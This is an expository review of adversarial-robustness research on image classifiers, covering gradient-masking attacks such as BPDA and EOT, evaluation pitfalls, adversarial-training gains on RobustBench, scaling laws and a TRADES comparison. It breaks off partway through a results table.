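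An exact forward pass is a good default but not always the best choice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a randomised defence that combines the predictions of many internal layers by an unusual sorting rule. They replaced the rule with a plain average in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, this reduced robust accuracy from 54.0% under ordinary PGD to 32.6%. The attack worked better without the real rule because that rule made the loss so hard to maximise.

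BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because its gradients are approximate. The gradient of a poor stand-in can also point the wrong way. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) warns that careless use of BPDA often makes an attack weaker. This appears to have happened with BaRT, a defence that applies random transformations. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) reports that the BPDA attack in BaRT's original evaluation was ineffective on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, so the evaluation probably overstated BaRT's robustness. To judge a claim that a defence withstands BPDA, readers therefore need to know which stand-in the evaluators used.

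BPDA can also bypass vanishing and exploding gradients by treating the whole loop as one step with a simple derivative. Athalye and colleagues offer reparameterisation as an alternative. If the loop g moves every image into a restricted set, the attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs belong to that set, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z without differentiating the loop.

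### EOT: averaging over the defence's randomness

Against a randomised classifier f_r, the attacker cannot know which r the defence will draw, so the sensible aim is an image with a high loss on average. An average over draws is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇ₓ E_r[L(f_r(x), y)] = E_r[∇ₓ L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_{rᵢ}(x), y).

The attacker draws n values of r, computes a gradient for each and steps in the direction of the average gradient. The equality requires that the probabilities of the draws do not depend on x and that each f_r is differentiable.

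Some defences both randomise the image and contain steps with no useful derivative. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives the combined BPDA and EOT gradient for a defence that averages its logits over many random versions u₁, …, uₙ of the image:

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇_{uᵢ} L( (1/n) Σⱼ f(uⱼ), y ).

The attack computes the loss on the averaged logits, which the defence also uses to make its prediction. On the backward pass, it replaces the random preprocessor with the identity function.

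If one entry of the gradient varies between draws with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent draws has a standard error of σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. Under an ℓ∞ limit only the sign of each entry matters. For an entry with a true average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, assuming normally distributed noise, the figures are:

| Samples per step | Standard error | Chance of the right sign |
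|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% |

With one sample, 42% of such entries move the wrong way at each step, so the attack makes little progress and the measured accuracy is too high. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, reports PGD results with 5, 10 and 20 samples per step. Going from 5 to 20 samples lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points at a limit of 1/255 and by about 19 points at limits from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.34 points of the drop came between 10 and 20 samples, so accuracy had not yet levelled off. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) shows that this can affect how defences rank. On STL-10, another set of photographs, an adversarially trained network with random weights beat an ordinary adversarially trained network under plain PGD, but the advantage disappeared once the attack averaged its gradients.

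The number of samples needed depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues tried different numbers on 32 CIFAR-10 images and saw no consistent improvement beyond 100. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes at least 50 samples as a standard for randomised defences, but any fixed number will be too low for some defences and wasteful for others. It is safer to keep increasing the number until accuracy stops falling, and to publish the accuracy measured at each number.

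EOT is sometimes unnecessary. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* finds that most stochastic pre-processing defences are not random enough to withstand even plain PGD. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), CleverHans' summary of that work, reports that plain PGD already performs well on weakly randomised defences if it takes more and smaller steps. This makes sense because the noise is redrawn at every step, so taking many small steps averages it out much as taking many samples per step does. A fair test of EOT would therefore compare 100 steps of 20 samples with 2,000 steps of one sample.

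A randomised defence may also classify the same altered image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits one image repeatedly. If the defence is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, which is about 35% for p = 0.9 and N = 10. Accuracy measured on single submissions therefore does not describe a system that lets attackers try again.

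### AutoAttack's randomised version

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomised defences. At each step, APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same point. It makes one untargeted run with cross-entropy and one with the DLR loss, each of 100 steps, for a total of 4,000 gradients per image. Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the objective on average over 20 passes, and makes 1,000 attempts instead of 5,000 to save time. They left out FAB because it stops at or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation is likely to restore the correct label.

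They averaged accuracy over five runs. In nine evaluations of models from three papers, six at 8/255 and three at 4/255, robust accuracy was 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published figure. APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest single attack in every case, although it is often the weaker choice on deterministic networks. Twenty samples are a compromise, and AutoAttack does not take more if the gradients are still noisy.

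### Warning signs

Gradient masking often produces results that should be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack has more chances to raise the loss, so a worse result suggests that it got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
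- **An unlimited attack does not reduce accuracy to 0%.** Without a limit, the attacker can replace the photograph with one of another class.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.** They suggest 100,000 or more random points per image.
- **A larger limit does not help the attack.** Every change within a small limit is also within a larger one.

*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) shows why these checks are still needed when EOT uses many samples. It tested a randomised defence with 500 EOT samples, yet the most effective attack on CIFAR-10 was a black-box attack that transferred adversarial images from another model. The gradient attack had evidently missed some adversarial images, and more samples might not have found them.

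A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs, so Zhang and colleagues used two further checks. They plotted the loss along two directions around an image and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they switched the randomness off. They also applied Zimmermann and colleagues' unit test, in which the evaluator retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial neighbour, then runs the attack from the defence's own evaluation on the modified model. That attack found such a neighbour only 60% of the time.

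As a different kind of evidence, the defence's developers had shown that unlimited attacks on it produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do on many robust models. But on the same 100 images at 8/255, its accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9% under the best combination of adaptive attacks, so gradients that look meaningful to a person may still mislead an attack.

### The 2018 study

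Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defence papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that argued for white-box robustness without a proof. They reimplemented defences where necessary and kept to each paper's own threat model. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

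Six of the nine papers used CIFAR-10, and the study attacked the whole test set for these. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, the attacks lowered accuracy to 0% for thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning, and to 5% for a detector of adversarial images, all without adversarial training. PixelDefend fell to 9%, as mentioned earlier. The other two defences did not obfuscate gradients. Madry's adversarial training kept 47% accuracy at 0.031, and a variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015.

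The 47% figure was notable because the attacks made some progress without contradicting the original claim, and because Madry and colleagues had already checked for all the warning signs. The problem persisted after the study, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them.

### Stochastic activation pruning: a right verdict from a wrong attack

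Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly switches off neurons in a trained network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, draw r times from each layer's activations h, with replacement, and pick activation j with probability

p_j = |h_j| / Σₖ |h_k|.

SAP zeroes every activation that is never drawn. It divides the others by their probability of surviving, 1 − (1 − p_j)^r, so that each activation keeps its value on average. In a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r = 4 draws, the largest survives 87% of the time. The smallest survives 34% of the time, and when it does, its value rises from 1 to 2.9.

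On a ResNet-20, SAP lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. At a limit of 4/256, an iterative attack with ten gradient samples per step reduced SAP's accuracy to 76.7%, but adversarial images made for the plain network reduced it to 50.8%. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly. A white-box attacker can also make the images that worked better, so SAP's robust accuracy at this limit was at most 50.8%.

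Athalye and colleagues also used ten samples per step, and fixed an instability caused by dividing by survival probabilities close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy at 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, which made SAP a standard example of EOT's power. Two years later, Dhillon and Carlini found that the 0% came from a faulty copy of the defence. Carlini, who wrote the copy, had left out SAP's averaging of its output over many passes. He had then doubled the number of draws per layer to restore clean accuracy to about 83%, and this change weakened the defence.

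The EOT attack failed against a correct version of SAP that averages 100 passes. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it made SAP predict a chosen wrong class for fewer than half the images at 0.031. This may be because SAP's probabilities depend on the image, so averaging the gradients omits part of the true derivative. Images made for the plain network succeeded 70% of the time, which again suggested gradient masking. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, running SAP on the forward pass and computing gradients through the plain network. This reduced test accuracy to 0.1%.

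SAP therefore remains broken, but BPDA is the attack that breaks it. Its best-known robust accuracy at 0.031 is 0.1%. Dhillon and Carlini say that needing a different number of draws should have exposed the error, and that they found it only because both groups had released their code.

Attack code can also violate the threat model. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation applied the perturbation limit separately to each stage of a multi-stage attack, so the total change could be up to ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, who co-developed the defence, found the bug. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original photographs and the original defence.

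## How much does adversarial training achieve, and where did its gains come from?

Adversarial training was one of the few defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018, and the networks at the top of RobustBench still rely on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 has risen from 44.04% for the original version to 73.71% for the leading entry, although the basic procedure has changed little. Most of the gain came from extra training images (first real, later generated), larger networks and longer training.

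### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as two nested problems:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner problem is the attacker's search for the worst permitted change δ. The outer problem is the developer's search for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images x and labels y. On CIFAR-10, each training step goes as follows:

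1. Take a batch of training images, randomly cropped and flipped.
2. Attack each image with seven steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, each of two levels, at a limit of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images and continue with the next batch.

One PGD run per image is enough, because every image comes round again many times and gets a new random start each time.

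Step 3 treats δ as a constant, although a change in the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds here, since the network's function has kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many separate peaks in the loss, all of almost the same height. They conjectured that other gradient attacks would not find much higher ones.

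The result depends on the strength of the attack in step 2 and the size of the network. A network trained with the one-step FGSM at this limit learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. A small network trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image.

Their wide residual network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3% but gave the network 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, measured later, is less than two points lower, so the conjecture was fairly accurate for this network.

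The inner attack makes each training step take several times as much computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure this in forward passes in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An ordinary step takes three, one forward and about two for the gradient of the weights. Their method, which uses ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, takes 27, or nine times as much. By the same count, Mądry's seven steps take 14 and the weight update takes three, for a total of 17, or just under six times as much as an ordinary step.

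### From 44% to 74%

Carmon and colleagues made the largest advance in 2019 by adding unlabelled photographs to the training set. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) instead used artificial images from a generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) switched to a better generator. Peng and colleagues then changed the network's architecture, and Bartoldson's group scaled up the whole setup. The table gives accuracy in percent on all 10,000 test images at 8/255, from the 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench.

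| Entry | Network | Additional training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Peng and colleagues | modified WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27 | 71.07 |
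| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |

These milestones are not a complete list of records. The 66.10% entry was the best result without outside data, but a WRN-70-16 trained with extra real photographs had already reached 66.56%.

About half of the 15.5-point step from Mądry to Carmon comes from the 500,000 extra photographs. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training and no extra images, and got 50.80% under an attack that agrees closely with AutoAttack. This is 6.8 points above Mądry's network, with a smaller model. They kept the weights from the point in training with the highest validation accuracy, which probably explains part of the difference. Adding the photographs raised the result to 58.41%, and replacing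 the plain loss with TRADES raised it to 59.45%, almost the same as Carmon's figure. The first two results are averages over ten training runs, with a spread of about a quarter of a point.

Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the extra photographs, because the runs that included them also used larger batches and processed about 20 million images, counting repeats, compared with 10 million for the runs without.

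### Changing one thing at a time

Other pairs of results, from RobustBench and from Wang and colleagues, help to separate the causes. They again use AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set, and some add another attack that changes the result by 0.1 points or less. DDPM and the newer EDM are diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

| Change | Held fixed | Before | After | Gain |
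|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add real photographs | WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 65.87 | 8.73 |
| 1 million → 100 million DDPM images | WRN-28-10 | 60.73 | 63.38 | 2.65 |
| DDPM → EDM | WRN-28-10, 1 million images, 800 epochs | 60.73 | 63.96 | 3.23 |
| DDPM → EDM | WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 66.10 | 70.69 | 4.59 |
| ResNet-18 → WRN-28-10 | 100 million DDPM images | 58.50 | 63.38 | 4.88 |
| WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16 | 100 million DDPM images | 63.38 | 66.10 | 2.72 |
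| WRN-28-10 → WRN-70-16 | 1 million EDM images, 400 epochs | 63.35 | 65.54 | 2.19 |
| Peng's architecture | 50 million EDM images, 2,000 epochs | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |
| Add weight averaging | WRN-34-R, a reshaped WRN | 61.56 | 62.54 | 0.98 |

**Real photographs.** The extra photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset CIFAR-10 was drawn from, so they resemble the test set unusually closely. They have no CIFAR-10 labels, so an ordinary, non-robust classifier labels them. Few other tasks have a similar supply of matching images.

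Generated images can improve robustness even when the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient: the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is accurate enough, the generator rarely produces images that fool this classifier, and it produces realistic images often enough. An ordinary classifier is easy to attack but usually right about unattacked images, so it can label new ones for the robust network to learn from. Gowal and colleagues (2021) found that even random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution improved robustness somewhat, so not every image needs to be realistic. The new images also make it harder for the network to memorise its training set. Wang and colleagues report that with EDM's images,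 robust accuracy no longer declines late in training, as it often does without additional data.

In 2021, real photographs were still better than generated images as extra training data. With the same WRN-70-16 architecture, Rebuffi et al. reached 66.56% robust and 92.23% clean accuracy using real photographs, compared with 64.20% and 88.54% using a million generated images. Two years later, images generated by EDM gave better results than real photographs.

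Switching the image generator from DDPM to the newer EDM accounts for nearly all of the leaderboard's rise from 66.10% to 70.69%. In the comparison with a WRN-70-16, the switch gained 4.59 points with half as many images. People can't tell the two generators' images apart by eye, but EDM scores better on the usual measure of quality, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Without class labels, the FID is 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM. Part of the gain may come from more accurate labels. Wang and colleagues asked EDM for images of a given class, while the earlier work generated images without a class and had a classifier label them afterwards.

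The effect of the number of images is hard to separate from that of training time. An epoch here always means 50,000 images, however large the data set is. In 400 epochs with a million generated images, the network trains on each one about 14 times. In 2,000 epochs with 50 million, it trains on each one less than twice on average. For a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images, doubling both the epochs and the batch size raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%. With 50 million images and 1,600 epochs it reached 67.17%, so longer training helps mainly when there are new images to train on. But 20 million images and 2,400 epochs gave 67.31%, so images beyond the first 20 million seem to add little for a network of this size. Five repeats of one setting varied by about 0.12 points, so the difference between 67.17% and 67.31% could be chance.

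**Network size.** A WRN-70-16 has 267 million parameters, more than seven times as many as a WRN-28-10, and its robust accuracy in the table is two to three points higher. Further increases help less. In Rebuffi's experiments with a million generated images, increasing the depth from 70 to 106 raised robust accuracy from 64.20% to 64.58%.

**Architecture and weight averaging.** Peng's 0.38-point gain is about three times the spread between repeated runs, though Wang's group measured that spread on a smaller network. Weight averaging improves robustness with less computation. The developer keeps a running average of the weights during training, typically 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights, and uses the average for classification. Gowal and colleagues (2020) found that without additional data, weight averaging helps about as much as replacing plain adversarial training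 with TRADES.

Generative models may be useful for more than supplying extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, in more than 230 runs and with over 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total. Seven generator settings supplied images with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so a larger D always meant more distinct images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

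L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network and the second the loss from too few images. E′ remains however large both become. The loss is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. Image quality enters through E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28, and the other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line converts loss into accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with the CW loss, which is usually about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

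accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

For the record network, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training images and an FID of about 1.65, the formula's terms are 0.06 for network size, 0.08 for data and 0.56 for the floor. They total about 0.70, which converts to an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured result. The formula predicts that an infinitely large network would add about four points, and unlimited images of the same quality would add between five and six. With both, accuracy would reach about 84%. With perfect images (an FID of 0), the floor drops to 0.48, which gives the predicted plateau of about 90%.

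Training takes about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record network. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times as much, the fitted loss is 0.61 (about 80% accuracy) with images of roughly today's quality and 0.53 (about 86%) with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to the plateau would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 of 2024's leading AI chips about 3,000 years. They also estimate that people score about 90% on the attacked images.

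The fit passed one real test by predicting the loss for two generator settings that were not used to make it. The plateau is much less certain, because every network used in the fit was smaller than the record network and saw at most a fifth as many images. That makes 90% a long extrapolation. An alternative formula that treats poor images differently has a loss floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which corresponds to 87% on the same straight line. Both formulas describe one family of networks and one training recipe, so they estimate how far scaling can take this method, and a better method could have a different ceiling.

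The law was more immediately useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of compute. Under it, N and D should increase at about the same rate, so Wang's WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images used to train it. A WRN-82-8 trained on more images with the same compute reached 71.59%, 0.9 points above Wang's network, even though its 79 million parameters were less than a third as many. The record network gained another 2.1 points using about seven times the compute. Real images hardly matter at this stage except for training the generator. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, which is also above the result Wang obtained with a mixture of real and generated images.

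### Vision transformers and other claims above 73.71%

WideResNets are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with small filters. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Wu, Song and colleagues presented two ViTs with 2×2-pixel patches in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025). They trained both on a mix of CIFAR-10's training images and Wang's 50 million EDM images, using TRADES with ten PGD steps, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

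| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

One table in the paper gives the last result as 74.94. With the same generated images, batch size and number of epochs, ViT-L/2 is 1.5 points more robust than the WRN-70-16. Training it five times as long adds another 2.8 points, so longer training accounts for more of the gain than the change of architecture. The comparison with Bartoldson's network is more favourable to the transformer. Both trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, and ViT-L/2 scored 1.3 points higher with fewer parameters and fewer distinct images.

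Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. When they retrained a WRN-28-10 with the new one, it gained only 0.11 points, so the optimiser alone does not explain the transformers' lead. They kept no validation images and compared training settings by accuracy on the test set. Results ranged only from 70.69% to 71.31% as they varied the weight of the TRADES penalty, so choosing settings on the test set could have inflated the final figure by a few tenths of a point, but not by several points.

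Transformers depend heavily on generated data. Wu's group trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and generated images, then tested it with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. This is the cleanest evidence for the value of generated data, because the network, training length and attack stayed the same. It also helps explain why earlier transformers did poorly, the best of which in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, an XCiT-L12, has a robust accuracy of 57.58%.

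That copy does not list ViT-B/2 or ViT-L/2, so the 74.97% relies on Wu's own run of AutoAttack. The figure is plausible because the networks are deterministic and have no component that obviously hides gradients. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to Bartoldson's network, has the only AutoAttack result on the leaderboard above 73.71%. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that uses BPDA.

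Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims 76.4% robust accuracy, also by modifying Bartoldson's network. The new final layer assigns each image to the nearest of ten class averages, which it computes partly from the network's own predictions for the other images in the same batch. Wang acknowledges that this obscures the gradients and makes the output change abruptly, and therefore attacks two smoother substitutes, transfers the resulting images to the modified network, and also runs Square Attack. The claim needs independent testing before it can count as a record. Wang's attacks are slightly weaker than AutoAttack on the unmodified network, leaving it at 74.1%, and an image's predicted label can now depend on the other images in its batch. The change also lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

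### The price

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry's network by 7.9 points. Additional data has reduced this loss and raised robust accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' 2020 experiments, adding the 500,000 photographs raised clean accuracy from 84.85% to 90.93%. ViT-L/2, at 95.76%, is more accurate on unaltered images than Mądry's undefended network was. But undefended networks have improved too, and the best are now close to 100%, so a robust classifier still makes several times as many errors on unaltered images as they do.

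The compute needed for adversarial training has risen. In 2020, adversarially training a WRN-28-10 without extra data took an hour and a half on 32 Google TPU cores. Training the record WRN-94-16 took about a thirtieth of the compute that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama 7B, a language model trained on a trillion tokens. Nearly all of this compute is needed only once, during training. An adversarially trained network then classifies an image in a single forward pass, like an undefended network of the same size. Training a smaller network for longer can reduce the compute needed per image. The scaling law predicts that a network with half the optimal number of parameters can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute.

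## Does TRADES beat plain adversarial training under equal conditions?

With equal network sizes and training settings, TRADES is about one to two points more robust than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, and it loses about as much clean accuracy. The gap between the best-known published networks is about nine points. In the 2 April 2026 copy of RobustBench, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and Mądry's original network 44.04%, both with a WRN-34-10. Most of that gap comes from differences in training settings.

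### Two kinds of error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. On the leaderboard's figures, TRADES has a higher natural error than Mądry's network (15.08% against 12.86%) but a much lower boundary error (31.84% against 43.10%).

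Reducing either natural or robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stripes as wide as the perturbation limit, labelled alternately positive and negative. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error.

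A count of errors has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth substitute. With two classes, the network can output a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction. If a correctly classified image is within reach of the boundary, some permitted x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. A decreasing loss φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 is then at least 1 for that image, which gives an upper bound:

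boundary error ≤ E[ max_{x′} φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ ) ].

This bound measures only whether the prediction changes, so the correct label does not appear in it. The positive constant λ sets the scale.

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss, a step they call heuristic, so the two-class guarantee does not automatically carry over. The usual form of the TRADES loss is

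−log p_y(x) + β · max_{δ∈Δ} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ),

where β = 1/λ and p(x) is the list of class probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Plain adversarial training instead uses −log p_y(x + δ), which compares the prediction on the attacked image directly with the label.

During training, PGD searches for the change to the image that most increases the divergence. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image, so the search has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

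### What β trades

Suppose two networks classify the same photograph of a cat. Network A is more confident on the unaltered image, and network B changes its prediction less under attack. The probabilities are made up, and the attack doesn't change those of the other eight classes.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, unaltered image | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.30 |
| Cat and dog, attacked image | 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.48 and 0.37 |
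| Cross-entropy, unaltered image | 0.357 | 0.598 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.208 | 0.012 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.61 | 0.67 |
| Plain adversarial training loss | 0.92 | 0.73 |

With β = 1, network A has the lower loss even though the attack changes its prediction from cat to dog. With β = 6, network B's loss is clearly lower. The two losses are equal when β is about 1.2.

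Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on a ResNet-18, using PGD-20 at 0.031 on the test set:

| β | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 1 to 3 increases robust accuracy by 5.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.2. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1.

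The TRADES paper reports 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20 for a WRN-34-10 trained with β = 6, and 56.43% with 1,000 steps. AutoAttack later reduced this to 53.08%, a normal gap for adversarially trained networks. The paper also lists 81.24% under a C&W attack with the same perturbation limit. The PGD results put the true figure at least 24 points lower, so this C&W attack must have been very weak.

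### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's training and tested the network throughout with PGD-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test set rose to 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. The decline was smaller, at 2.7 points, under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255.

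The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point by accuracy on the test set slightly inflates the result, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. With this method, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at its best point on the test set.

Other remedies worked less well when training ran to the end. Penalising large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images gave final robust accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2%. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

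Generated images largely prevent the decline. Wang and colleagues found the best weights at epoch 86 or 88 of 400 when they trained without generated images, and at the end of training when they used 20 million.

TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its training code to the end, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The published TRADES network avoided this decline because its training stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped, whereas Mądry's training ran for all 200 epochs. The leaderboard's nine-point gap is therefore between a network that stopped training early and one that did not.

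With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the TRADES paper's own PGD-20 attack, about a point above TRADES. On the leaderboard, Rice's network has 53.42% under AutoAttack, against 53.08% for TRADES. But this comparison is unequal as well:

- RobustBench lists Rice's network as a WRN-34-20, which has twice the width of the TRADES network. The paper itself describes a WRN-28-10 and calls it the same architecture as TRADES, although Zhang and colleagues used a WRN-34-10.
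- Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, compared with 0.0002 for TRADES. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update, and it has a large effect on robustness.
- The TRADES figure is for the slightly easier limit of 0.031.

### The same settings for both

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the training settings of more than twenty methods and found that the settings differed widely. They then trained models with plain adversarial training and with TRADES for 110 epochs, and kept the weights with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives results under AutoAttack at 8/255, without additional data. "Normalisation" refers to layers that rescale the network's activations. These layers can use either the current batch's statistics or stored averages while the training attacks are being created.

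| Network | Weight decay | Normalisation | Plain: clean | Plain: robust | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | batch | 86.14 | 48.72 | 84.50 | 50.94 | 2.22 |
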